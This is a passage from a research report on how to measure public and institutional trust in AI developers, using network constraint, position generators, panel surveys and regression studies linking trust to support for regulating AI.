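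Cᵢ = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σₖ pᵢₖ × pₖⱼ)²

Here i is a person or organisation, j is each of its contacts in turn, and pᵢⱼ is the share of i's relations that go to j. The second term adds indirect ties by multiplying, for every other contact k, the share of i's relations that go to k by the share of k's relations that go to j. Burt multiplies the result by 100.

Suppose an outside evaluator tests models for three labs, A, B and C, and divides its work equally among them. If the labs have no ties to each other, the indirect terms are zero and constraint is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33, or 33. Now suppose A and B form a partnership, and each divides its relations equally between its partner and the evaluator. The evaluator's figure for A becomes 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. The figure for B is also 1/2, and C's is still 1/3. Constraint rises to (1/2)² + (1/2)² + (1/3)² = 0.61, or 61. The table adds three more cases.

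| The evaluator's clients | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Six labs, equal shares, no ties among them | 17 |
| Three labs, equal shares, no ties among them | 33 |
| Three labs, equal shares, two of them partners | 61 |
| Three labs, 80% of the work for one and 10% for each of the others, no ties among them | 66 |
| Three labs, equal shares, all partners of each other | 93 |

Burt's *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* reports an average network constraint score of 27.9 across 841 observations of managers. Managers with less constraint tended to get better evaluations, larger bonuses and earlier promotion.

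Johnson and Sasson (2026), in *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, argue that such results are weak evidence about structural holes. They simulated more than 80,000 plausible networks and found that differences in constraint came overwhelmingly from how many contacts people had and how unevenly they divided their relations among them. Ties between the contacts, which the theory is about, made little difference, though they matter much more in a network as small as the evaluator's.

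This is a serious problem for research on managers' careers, but it may make constraint more useful for judging evaluators. An evaluator that does 80% of its work for one lab has a strong reason to keep that lab happy, and its constraint score would be high. When an evaluator's clients have no ties to each other, constraint is the sum of the squared shares of its work that go to each client. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is. A regulator checking an evaluator's independence could use the Herfindahl index, which is simpler, and check separately whether the clients are partners.

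### Do networks and trust answers agree?

Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital I*, had far better network data than any survey can provide. They analysed the Facebook friendships of 72.2 million Americans aged 25 to 44 and compared three forms of social capital across the country:

- **Connectedness** is friendship between different kinds of people. The main measure, economic connectedness, is twice the share of better-off friends among people in the poorer half of the population, so a score of 1 means that half their friends are better off.
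- **Cohesion** is how closely knit a network is. One measure is clustering, the share of pairs of a person's friends who are also friends with each other.
- **Civic engagement** includes the share of users in volunteering or activism groups and the number of civic organisations for the size of the population. These figures use no friendship data at all.

A county could rank high or low on "social capital" depending on which of the three forms a researcher measured. Across counties, economic connectedness had a correlation of only 0.01 with clustering and 0.46 with volunteering. Children from poor families tended to reach higher incomes in counties with more economic connectedness, with a correlation of 0.65, but the correlation between their incomes and a widely used index of civic participation was only 0.06.

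None of those county measures is a trust question. *Social capital in the United Kingdom* (Harris, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) compared friendships with trust in a survey of about 4,000 British Facebook users. People with the largest share of friends in the top tenth by income (about one in five) reported 23% greater trust than people with the smallest share (about one in forty). The comparison adjusted for respondents' own income, but it doesn't show that having rich friends makes people more trusting. Trusting people may, for instance, find it easier to make friends outside their own circle.

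Other studies found weaker or more complicated links. *Questions of trust in health research on social capital* (Carpiano and Fitterer, 2014) used a large Canadian survey and found that trust in people generally and trust in neighbours were only modestly related to respondents' networks. Carpiano and Fitterer judged answers about trust an inadequate substitute for network data. *The relationship among generalized trust, social networks, and social resources* (Son and Sung, 2024) used a position generator in 30 countries and found that trust in strangers was linked to networks mainly through weak ties, such as acquaintances. *It Matters Whom You Know* (2022) surveyed 1,000 Poles and found that people who bridged different parts of a network were more trusting, while people with many ties to others like themselves, mostly relatives, were less trusting. But British Facebook users with tightly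 knit circles reported more trust. The two findings may be compatible, because friends can know each other without being relatives or alike.

A network measure's predictive value can change when researchers use it in a new setting. In the US, Chetty and colleagues found that friendships between people with no mutual friends were only weakly related to children's later incomes. When Harris and colleagues published fuller British results in December 2025, the correlation was 0.70, stronger than for economic connectedness. Both studies used the same platform and very similar methods. Applying a measure of friendships to companies is a much bigger change than applying it to friendships in another country.

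### A position generator for AI

Researchers could adapt Lin's tool by asking respondents whether they know someone in each of five positions in and around the AI industry: an employee of a frontier lab, someone at an outside organisation that tests models, a government official who regulates AI, a university AI researcher, and a journalist who covers AI. They could use Van Der Gaag and Snijders's rule about meeting in the street to define knowing someone. Respondents who know someone in a position would also say how close the contact is, where the contact works, and whether the two have ever discussed AI companies. The survey would ask about these discussions because a cousin who never mentions his job at a lab is unlikely to affect anyone's opinion of it.

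It would be more useful to count the positions in which a respondent knows someone than to score their prestige, which would be pointless here because it doesn't matter whether a regulator outranks a journalist. Positions outside the labs should also be counted separately, since contacts there are freer to contradict a company's account of itself. Researchers could also score closeness, giving one point for an acquaintance, two for a friend and three for a relative. The table scores three invented respondents.

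| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | – | Relative | – |
| Outside evaluator | – | – | – |
| Regulator | – | – | Acquaintance |
| AI researcher | – | – | Friend |
| Journalist | – | – | Acquaintance |
| **Positions reached** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Positions outside the labs** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Closeness points** | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Ben and Carla have similar closeness scores but very different information. Ben's comes from his sister, who has a stake in the company, while Carla has three sources who don't work for a lab. Researchers should therefore report the positions separately rather than rely on a total.

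Nearly everyone would score like Ana. Suppose the frontier labs employ 20,000 people in a country of 260 million adults, and 500 adults know each employee. Even if no two employees shared an acquaintance, only 10 million people, or just under 4% of adults, would know one. A survey of 1,000 adults would include about 38 of them. If half of those 38 trusted the lab, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points.

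The problem is worse for evaluators. If there were 1,000 of them, about two respondents in a survey of the same size would know one. If 2% of the other respondents said yes by mistake, perhaps because they mistook a software tester for an evaluator, there would be 20 false yeses and two true ones. Such an item would add the kind of noise that the 2015 study of occupations found.

A larger sample would include more people with ties to a lab, but they would still be unusual in other ways. Many would probably live near a lab, earn more than average and work in technology, and any of these could affect their trust in AI companies.

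The tool would work better with small groups whose jobs bring them close to the industry, such as legislators' staff, civil servants and technology reporters. Many may know somebody at a lab, and their opinions have more influence on the rules. A high score would show that the labs have access to them, but not whether this has made them better informed or easier to lobby.

A resource generator might suit the general public better, because it asks what a contact can do rather than where the contact works. Researchers could ask, "Do you know anyone who could tell you whether to believe an AI company's safety claims?" A nephew who studies computer science might qualify. The answers would depend on how much respondents trust their contacts' judgment, but they would at least show how many people have someone to ask.

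### Mapping organisations

Labs have few personal ties to the public but many ties to other organisations. A researcher would map these by listing labs, evaluators, government bodies and universities, then looking for evidence of a tie between each pair. Four kinds of evidence seem most useful.

| Evidence | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff moves | Friendships and shared knowledge | People also leave after a quarrel |
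| Contracts | Payment, and perhaps dependence | The terms may be secret |
| Testing agreements | Access to models | Access can be brief or shallow |
| Joint papers | Researchers who have worked together | Two authors don't speak for two organisations |

Adding these ties together would be a mistake, because a joint paper and a contract that pays half of an evaluator's payroll are different kinds of tie. Ties between organisations also depend partly on particular employees, unlike the ties between friends in most network studies. If the one official a lab's staff trust takes another job, the testing agreement stays in force, but people may stop speaking frankly.

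Political scientists have made similar maps in environmental policy. *Generalized Trust in Multi-organizational Policy Arenas* mapped the policy networks of 22 American estuaries and compared them with how much the participants trusted others. Participants nearer the centre of their network were more trusting, and their position predicted trust better than the network's density did. Coleman's reasoning implies that trust should be highest in the densest networks.

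If the same is true of AI, a government that consults only the best-connected people in the field will overestimate how much people in the field trust each other. A map would also show weak points in oversight. Suppose three labs share their test results only with one government institute. If a new government closed it, nobody could compare the labs. But trust among organisations isn't public trust, and a lab could get on well with every evaluator and regulator on the map while most voters distrusted it.

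### Trust through go-betweens

Most people can't check a lab's safety claims, so those who believe the claims may do so because they trust someone who can check them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is unsafe, and then an evaluator reports finding no problem. If she believes the evaluator catches and reports 90% of unsafe models and never raises a false alarm, her estimate falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. Her estimate falls to about 18% if she believes the evaluator catches only half, and stays at 30% if she thinks it would approve any model.

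A second evaluator helps only if it does its own work. Suppose two evaluators each catch half of all unsafe models, and after a clean report from the first, someone puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 18%. A clean report from the second lowers that estimate to about 10% if the two worked independently, but leaves it at 18% if the second merely repeated the first one's findings. This is Burt's point about redundant contacts, who tend to have the same information because they are close to each other or to the same third parties. Three endorsements from organisations that all relied on one set of tests should therefore reassure people no more than one endorsement would.

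Go-betweens can also distort what they pass on. Information tends to become less accurate as it moves along a chain, and a reader may learn of a test only from a journalist's summary of an evaluator's summary. Burt noted that someone who bridges a structural hole can gain by giving each side an ambiguous or distorted account. For example, an evaluator could describe a model's faults frankly to the lab that pays it but vaguely to the public.

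An experiment could measure how much of the public's trust in a lab depends on the people who check it. Researchers would describe the same lab to everyone, and tell a random half of respondents that a named evaluator tests its models. Suppose 35% of the first group trust the lab, compared with 50% of those told about the evaluator. If researchers then told the second group that the testing had stopped, and trust fell back to 35%, the extra 15 points depended on the evaluator. They could also name different evaluators to different groups to find out whether it matters who pays for the tests. The polls can't show this, because their questions were about independent experts in general.

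The studies that compared networks with answers to questions about trust were about trust in other people or trust among members of a policy network. They don't show whether people who know a lab employee trust the lab more than similar people who don't, how far trust in an evaluator carries over to the labs it tests, or what happens to trust in a lab when its evaluator misses a serious fault.

### Which network tools transfer

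The name generator doesn't work for AI developers because it records close personal ties, and hardly anyone has such a tie to a lab. Membership counts don't work either, because being a company's customer doesn't make someone a member of a group.

Researchers can use the position generator with officials, legislators' staff and journalists if they replace its occupations with positions in and around the AI industry. It does not work for the general public, because mistaken answers could easily outnumber true ones. Researchers can use the resource generator with the public if they change the questions, but it would measure whether people have someone to ask about AI companies, not whether they trust the companies.

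Coleman's closure does not apply to a lab's users, though it can describe how closely labs, evaluators and regulators watch each other. Burt's constraint can apply to evaluators if researchers calculate it from each client's share of an evaluator's work or income, and treat a high score as a sign of dependence. The Facebook measures do not apply because they describe friendships between people rather than a user's relationship with a lab.

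## Repeated surveys and panels: how stable trust in developers is

Suppose 30% of the public trusts an AI lab this year and 30% trusts it next year. They may be the same people, or half of them may have lost trust while an equal number gained it. A regulator who wants to plan around public trust needs to know which. A month of bad news about the lab probably won't shift the figure much if people hold firm opinions. But if opinions change easily and the changes have cancelled out, one widely reported scandal could push many people in the same direction.

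### Three senses of stability

Stability can mean that the national average stays the same, that individuals keep their rank, or that each person gives the same answer every time. In the invented example below, four people rate their trust in a lab from 0 to 10. The last three columns show three ways a second survey might turn out.

| | First survey | Average holds | Ranks hold | Answers hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
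| Dev | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Ella | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Farid | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Grace | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **Average** | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Intraclass correlation** | – | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

A poll that reported only averages would show no change in the "average holds" column, even though everyone's answer moved by four points. It would show a sharp fall in the "ranks hold" column, but not that Grace still trusts the lab most and Dev least.

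The intraclass correlation (ICC) in the bottom row is the share of all the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = between-person variance ÷ (between-person variance + within-person variance)

When the overall average stays the same but people swap places, their personal averages over the two surveys are 4, 6, 4 and 6. Each is one point from the overall average of 5, so the between-person variance is 1. Each answer is two points from that person's own average, so the within-person variance is 4, and the ICC is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.20. When people keep their ranks, the personal averages are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have a variance of 5. Each answer is one point from the person's own average, so the within-person variance is 1, and the ICC is 5 ÷ (5 + 1) = 0.83. Statistical software corrects for having only a few answers per person, which would lower both figures.

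So the ICC can be high even when average trust falls. The ordinary correlation between the two surveys is even less sensitive to a fall. It would be 1 in the "ranks hold" column, where trust dropped by two points. To judge stability, a researcher needs both the average and one of these measures, and only a panel study can provide both.

### How stable political trust is

Political scientists have followed trust in governments and parliaments for decades, so their panels are a useful benchmark. In *Stability and Change in Political Trust*, Devine and Valgarðsson analysed six panels from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States, covering 1965 to 2020. They found that most adults' trust is stable in the long term. Over 19 years, 58% of Swiss respondents moved by no more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

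Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that lies between people. In the Dutch panel, the standard deviation was 1.78 between people and 1.12 within the same person over time. Squaring these gives variances of 3.17 and 1.25, so the ICC is 3.17 ÷ (3.17 + 1.25) = 0.72. It is 0.72 in the British panel and 0.71 in the Swiss one, so about 70% of the variation in political trust reflects lasting differences between people.

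Most of the change in individuals' answers appeared within about a year. Dutch respondents' answers differed from their first ones by an average of 1.1 points after about a year, and by only 1.5 points after 12 years. If people had drifted steadily, the difference would have been much larger by then, so much of it is probably short-term movement or the imprecision of someone torn between a 5 and a 6.

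Political shocks changed trust, but the effects faded. Dutch voters whose party lost its place in government became about one point less trusting on the 11-point scale, and the gap in trust between winners and losers closed after roughly a year. Average trust in the Swiss government fell from 5.67 in 2008 to 5.40 in 2009, after the financial crisis, and recovered to 5.76 by 2011. Changes in people's own lives were associated with only small changes in trust. In Britain, trust fell by about 5% when people became unemployed and rose by less than 2% when they got a degree.

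Trust was less stable among young people. One American panel interviewed people at about 18, 35 and 50, and their trust at 18 correlated at only 0.14 with their trust at 35. In a Swiss panel, trust also changed much more among respondents who joined before they were 16 than among older respondents.

Americans' trust was less stable than Europeans' even among adults. In a panel from 2016 to 2019, answers a year apart had correlations of 0.35 to 0.48, compared with 0.66 for the first two Dutch waves. The American question offered only three answers, which lowers correlations, and a new president took office early in the period. Trust in American AI companies could therefore look volatile compared with Dutch political trust even if it is about as stable as American political trust.

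Stable trust isn't always a good sign. Devine and Valgarðsson point out that if trust is supposed to be a judgement of how authorities behave, it is worrying that it changes so little when they behave badly. It would also be worrying if an AI lab's reputation never suffered from anything the lab did.

### Diffuse and specific support

The political scientist David Easton explained why some attitudes might outlast bad news. Specific support is approval of what an institution or its leaders have done lately, whereas diffuse support is a lasting attachment to the institution and its principles. Easton thought diffuse support was a "reservoir of goodwill" that would keep people loyal through a period of poor performance. Pippa Norris later described support as a continuum instead, from approval of current leaders to national identity.

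*The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) tested these ideas using about 34,000 people's answers to eight questions across 29 waves of a German panel between October 2016 and October 2024. Satisfaction with the chancellor and the government swung sharply during the Covid pandemic and after the change of government in 2021, while opposition to dictatorship and identification with Germany barely moved. Answers to all eight questions nevertheless reflected a single underlying attitude, which fits Norris's account better than Easton's.

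If specific support falls first, satisfaction with the government should fall before trust in parliament does. To check this, Menzner and Schweizer measured whether a person whose answer to one question was unusually low for her later gave an unusually low answer to another. The effect ran in both directions, but it was about four times as large from satisfaction with the chancellor to later trust in parliament as in the reverse direction (0.147 against 0.035 standard deviations).

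They tested the reservoir with a model that, in simplified form, is:

change in diffuse support = b₀ + b₁ × change in specific support + b₂ × earlier specific support + b₃ × (change in specific support × earlier specific support)

If the reservoir works, b₃ is negative, because people who were satisfied before react less to a new disappointment. For example, if b₁ is 0.5 and b₃ is −0.05, with satisfaction measured from 0 to 10, a one-point fall in satisfaction would lower diffuse support by 0.4 points among people whose earlier satisfaction was 2, but by only 0.1 points among those at 8. In their actual data, Menzner and Schweizer found only weak evidence of such a buffer.

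For an AI developer, specific support would be approval of its latest model or its handling of a recent incident. Diffuse support would be a belief, for example, that the company will act responsibly even when that is expensive, or that private companies should be building such systems at all. If support for developers works like political support in Germany, years of popular products may do little to protect trust in a developer when it disappoints the public.

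### Is the average for AI companies stable?

Each spring, Bentley University and Gallup ask Americans how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. According to Bentley-Gallup (2025), the share who answered "some" or "a lot" rose from 21% in 2023 to 23% in 2024 and 31% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share then fell to 27%.

Whether that last fall exceeds sampling error depends on the standard error of each figure:

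standard error = √(D × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share, n is the number of respondents and D is the design effect, the extra uncertainty from weighting the sample. The 2025 survey had 3,007 respondents and a published margin of error of 2.8 points, which implies a D of about 2.45. The 2026 survey had 3,270 respondents (Gallup, 2026). If its design effect was similar, the standard errors are 1.32 points for 2025 and 1.22 for 2026. The standard error of the difference is √(1.32² + 1.22²) = 1.80, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.5 points.

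A four-point fall is just outside that margin. But both percentages are rounded, so the unrounded difference could be from about three to five points, and three would be inside the margin. The fall is probably real, especially as the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the same surveys. The evidence for the earlier rise is stronger. Bentley-Gallup (2024) had 5,835 respondents and a margin of 2.1 points, so the margin for the change from 2024 to 2025 is about three points, and the eight-point increase was well over twice that.

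Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Margins of error are larger for smaller groups, and if each survey included 400 people under 30, the margin for the change would be about nine points, only just below the ten-point fall in trust. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) puts distrust at 79% in this group, the highest of any age group. If opinions of companies become more stable with age, as political trust does, some of this distrust could last, though the strongest evidence on political trust concerns people younger than 18.

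Responses hardly changed in another repeated survey. *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it* (Lee, 2025) reports 14 waves of a survey by the research company Conjointly between June 2023 and December 2025. In each wave, between 26% and 35% of about 500 Americans agreed that software that uses AI is trustworthy. Even if opinion never changed, 14 samples of 500 people would typically produce a range of about seven points, close to the nine observed.

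The flat line may still hide a decline in trust. Over the whole period, an average of 44% of ChatGPT users agreed, compared with 20% of non-users. Meanwhile, the share of people who had used ChatGPT rose from 29% to 54%. If agreement had stayed at 44% and 20% within the two groups, the growth in users would have raised the overall figure from about 27% to 33%. Lee found no upward trend after the end of 2023, when much of that rise should have happened. Perhaps people who started using ChatGPT later trusted AI less than the early users did, or perhaps existing users lost trust. Telling these explanations apart would take a panel, because separate samples don't follow the same people over time.

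Bentley-Gallup's question, like Pew's, covers any business that uses AI, and Conjointly's is about software, so neither is about frontier developers. Still, the share who trusted businesses with AI stayed between 21% and 31% over Bentley-Gallup's four surveys. This suggests that an official making plans in 2023 could have counted on most people being distrustful for the next three years, but not on a particular level of trust.

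### Named companies and the parties

Morning Consult's daily tracking is the closest thing to a continuous record of trust in named labs. Laughlin averages the net trust scores of ten AI brands, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini. The average rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to about 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Surveys taken only in April 2025 and April 2026 would have missed the peak.

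The average also hides differences between brands. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Gemini gained 6 points of net trust and xAI lost 5.5, while Anthropic gained 1.4 and OpenAI lost 2.2. The changes for Anthropic and OpenAI are too small to interpret. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people per brand each month. Even with 5,000 in both months, the margin of error on the change would be about 2 points for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. With 700, it would be nearly 8 for OpenAI. xAI's loss would exceed its margin even with samples of 700, because so few people have an opinion of the company that its net score varies less between samples.

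Party differences have changed more clearly. The annual Axios Harris Poll scores the reputations of 100 highly visible companies. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026, the gap was 12 points. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had clashed publicly with the Trump administration earlier that year.

A gap like OpenAI's can open without any change in the national average. If a company's score rises from 65 to 70 among Republicans and falls from 64 to 59 among Democrats, the gap grows from 1 point to 11 while the average of the two groups stays at 64.5. Political trust in Britain changed in a similar way. Devine and Valgarðsson found that before the 2016 referendum, people who wanted to remain in the European Union were considerably more trusting than those who wanted to leave, but by 2020 they were less trusting.

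In Laughlin's series, the partisan gap widened mostly because Democrats' average net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, by contrast, trust in businesses' use of AI fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%. The surveys may disagree because a Republican can admire OpenAI as an American technology company and still not want her employer or insurer to use its models. A reputation score is also broader than trust, since it can reflect admiration for a company's products or success.

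Partisan trust is a poor basis for long-term planning. If Republicans trust OpenAI partly because a Republican president favours AI, their trust could fall when the presidency changes hands, whatever the company does. That would be a form of the Dutch election effect.

### Which surveys follow the same people

Annenberg's is the only American survey here that reports how the same people's answers changed. Gallup recruits its respondents from a standing panel, so it may have interviewed some of the same people in more than one year, but its published trend compares each year's whole sample. The table lists what each series can show.

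| Series | Object of trust | Interval | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup | Businesses that use AI | A year | Each year's sample |
| Axios and the Harris Poll | Reputation of named companies | A year | Each year's sample |
| Laughlin | Named AI brands | Daily, reported by month or quarter | Each period's sample |
| Lee | AI software | About two to four months | Each wave's sample |
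| Annenberg Public Policy Center | None (attitudes to AI and its regulation) | About four months | The same people, and each wave's sample |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and reached 1,241 of them again in June and July. Their answers in the two waves correlated at 0.64 on AI's likely effect on the country and 0.55 on new data centres in their area. In the British political panel, answers about political trust given four months apart correlated at 0.71. Americans' opinions about AI seem somewhat less settled than Britons' political trust, although the questions and answer scales differ.

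The two Annenberg questions also show why the average and the correlation should be examined separately. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed (42% and then 39%), although many people changed their answers. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, and the people who changed their answers on that question mostly moved towards opposition.

Following the same people also makes changes easier to detect. Annenberg's margin of error for the rise in opposition to data centres was nearly ±5 points when it treated its two waves as separate samples. The margin fell to about ±3.5 points when it used only the people who had answered twice, because lasting differences between them cancelled out.

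A panel is useful only if its questions stay the same, and few questions about AI do. In *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, Rafe and Das (2026) looked for comparable questions in four Pew surveys between November 2021 and August 2024. Nine subjects came up more than once, two of them in three surveys and seven in only two. None was trust in companies. In their study of metaphors, Cheng and colleagues did keep the same three statements every month, on whether AI would be accurate, good for most people and safe to use. Replacing "AI" with a lab's name would turn these into statements about a developer, though "accurate" would have to become something like "competent".

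### What happens after an event

Laughlin links the fall in brand trust after October 2025 to news of layoffs, harm to chatbot users' mental health, and deepfakes. The timing fits, but several things happened at once, and a series of averages can't show which of them mattered.

Social media posts have exact dates, which may make them better suited to studying events. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 230,000 Reddit posts from 39 communities, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample of posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, and an OpenAI model then labelled the full set. Trust appeared in 31% of posts and distrust in 26%. The monthly share of trusting posts rose in mid-2023, after the release of GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and distrust jumped around OpenAI's developer conference late that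 year.

These results are weak evidence about trust in developers. The posts were mostly about whether the tools worked, and one that counted as distrust only complained that GPT-4 had stopped following instructions. People mentioned the companies responsible more often in distrustful posts than in trusting ones. Different people may also post in different months, so distrust could jump because new users have complaints, even if everyone else's opinion stays the same. Drexel University's summary of the study, *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, acknowledges that Reddit may not represent other people or other ways of talking about AI.

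Even the finding that trust was more common than distrust is uncertain. Among the posts that human annotators labelled and the researchers kept, 979 expressed distrust and 812 expressed trust. Among the posts that the model labelled, trust was more common. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but a five-point lead that depends on which posts are counted is weak evidence.

An event can also change what people talk about without changing what they think. Besides running their survey, Lai and colleagues studied posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. A surge in deepfakes in late August quickly changed which concerns people raised about AI, without a matching shift in how favourable the posts were. Someone who counted posts about deepfakes could have mistaken that surge for a collapse in trust.

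Researchers can estimate how an incident at one lab affects trust by comparing that lab with a competitor, as they can for cancelled subscriptions, provided they ask the same people about both labs before and after the incident. If trust in the first lab falls by 8 points and trust in the competitor falls by 3, the estimated effect is 5 points. That estimate is too low if the incident also reduced trust in the competitor, which could easily happen when many people don't distinguish between labs.

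The survey would then have to continue, because the effect might not last. If the 5 points halved every four months, only about half a point would remain after a year, and an annual survey could miss the effect entirely. If the full effect remained a year later, the change in people's opinion of the lab would be a lasting one.

### Is the trust diffuse or specific?

Trust in AI developers looks mostly specific so far. It rises and falls within months, and for OpenAI it has begun to follow party lines. The companies are also new to most people. Most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, for example, and people can't have a lasting attachment to a company they have never thought about. Most Americans may not yet have either specific support for a lab or a lasting attachment to one.

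There is some evidence of stability, but it comes from questions about AI itself rather than its developers. Conjointly's average hardly moved in two and a half years, and Annenberg's respondents were fairly consistent over four months. A person can have a settled view of the technology, perhaps based on her general attitude to science or big business, but only a passing impression of the companies that make it.

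Settling this would require a panel with both kinds of question. A specific question could be how well a named lab handled its latest release. A diffuse question could be whether the respondent would expect the same lab to report a dangerous fault that nobody else had noticed. If answers to the second question stayed steady while answers to the first rose and fell, the lab would have diffuse support. If they moved together, as several of the German measures did, a regulator should treat the trust figure as the public's current judgment of recent events.

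### How often to measure it

An annual survey can show whether most people trust AI companies, but it is too infrequent to guide decisions about a particular lab. Dutch voters' reaction to losing an election faded in about a year, and trust in AI brands rose and fell noticeably between two Aprils. Quarterly surveys would catch most such changes. A regulator would also need an extra wave within weeks of a serious incident, and the quarterly waves that follow would show whether the effect lasted.

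Sample size matters as much as frequency. A survey has about an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d if the number of people in each wave is at least:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × D × (1 − r) × (2.8 ÷ d)²

The new term, r, is the correlation between the same people's answers in the two waves, and it is zero for separate samples. If trust is about 30% and the design effect is like Bentley-Gallup's, detecting a change of four percentage points (d = 0.04) would take separate samples of about 5,000 people each, or a panel of about 2,500 with an r of 0.5. Only about 27% of the panel, or fewer than 700 people, would have an opinion of Anthropic, so smaller changes among people who know a less familiar lab would still be hard to detect.

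In a panel, some people drop out, and those who stay may start paying more attention to AI news because they expect more questions about it. Replacing a quarter of the panel in each wave would limit both problems, and comparing newcomers with long-standing members would show how much the interviews had changed people's answers.

Panel methods and the intraclass correlation can be used unchanged to study trust in AI developers, because they work the same way whatever the question is about. The existing survey series on trust in AI can be used only if pollsters change the questions as they would for a single poll, then keep the wording fixed and re-interview the same people. The distinction between diffuse and specific support also applies to developers, but researchers would have to write new questions about labs, since the political ones are about chancellors, parliaments and dictatorship.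 Counts of trusting and distrustful social media posts are not suitable, because they vary with what people are discussing and who is posting, and the posts are mostly about the tools rather than the developers.

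## Policy-attitude studies and models: whether trust in developers helps governance

Whether outcomes depend on trust is the hardest to check of the four tests of a resource. Hardly any studies have directly tested whether oversight works better or worse when public trust in AI developers changes. The closest evidence comes from surveys that relate trust to support for regulation, and from game-theory models of how users, developers and regulators respond to each other.

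### What governance could get from trust

Public trust in developers could help governance in at least five ways. Each implies a change that researchers should be able to observe when trust falls.

| What trust might provide | How it would help | What should happen if trust falls |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of voluntary commitments | Governments can leave some matters to company promises | More people want a law in place of the same promise |
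| Belief in self-reported safety results | A lab can reassure people by publishing its own tests | A good report changes few minds unless an outsider confirms it |
| Willingness to delegate decisions | Labs can decide when a model is safe to release | More people want someone else to decide |
| Cheaper monitoring | Regulators and users can check less | They check more, and oversight costs more per model |
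| Support for rules | Voters back the laws that oversight needs | Support rises if people want rules because they distrust companies, and falls if they think companies will evade any rule |

Lower trust would make oversight harder or more expensive in every row except the last, where it could help. Support for rules is also the only one of the five that researchers have studied in much depth through surveys.

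### Trust and support for slowing AI

The most detailed study is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). It uses a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 American adults from online panels answered between May and July 2023. The sample matched the census on age, education, race, gender, income and region.

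The survey measured trust in AI companies with three questions. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted companies as a part of AI systems. They also said whether they trusted the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. The measure of trust in government combined a similar 1-to-7 rating with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Trust in the technology covered chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. One of the four statements about risk was that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The other three were that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations.

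Bullock and colleagues then tried to predict support for two kinds of policy. One was slowing AI down, through public campaigns or government regulation. The other was a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient machines. In simplified form, each regression was:

support = b₁ × trust in government + b₂ × trust in companies + b₃ × trust in AI + b₄ × perceived risk + error

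They also adjusted for demographics, political orientation and how often people encountered AI. They jointly estimated the equations for slowing and banning because people who backed one policy usually backed the other. Each standardised coefficient in the table is the change in support, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| | Slowing AI, without risk | Bans, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, with risk |
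|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| **Variation explained** | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

Every coefficient except the 0.05 is statistically significant. So among otherwise similar people, those who trusted the government more wanted more regulation, and those who trusted AI companies more wanted less. The effect of company trust isn't large, and it is much smaller than the effect of perceived risk. The −0.27 coefficient means that someone whose trust in companies is one point lower on the seven-point scale scores about a quarter of a point higher on support for slowing AI.

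The result for government trust is easy to misread. On its own, it had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05). The positive coefficient appears only when the regression compares people with equal trust in companies. The two kinds of trust had a correlation of 0.50, and company trust had a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI. If a regression included only these two predictors, the coefficient for government trust would be:

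(−0.05 − 0.50 × −0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) = 0.21

People who trust the government tend to trust companies too, but trust in government is associated with more support for slowing AI and trust in companies with less. A rise in both would therefore not necessarily increase public support. The government measure is also partly about power rather than trust. When Bullock and colleagues used only the direct rating of trust, the coefficients for the two policies both fell to 0.09, from 0.23 and 0.20.

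### Slowing AI and supervising it

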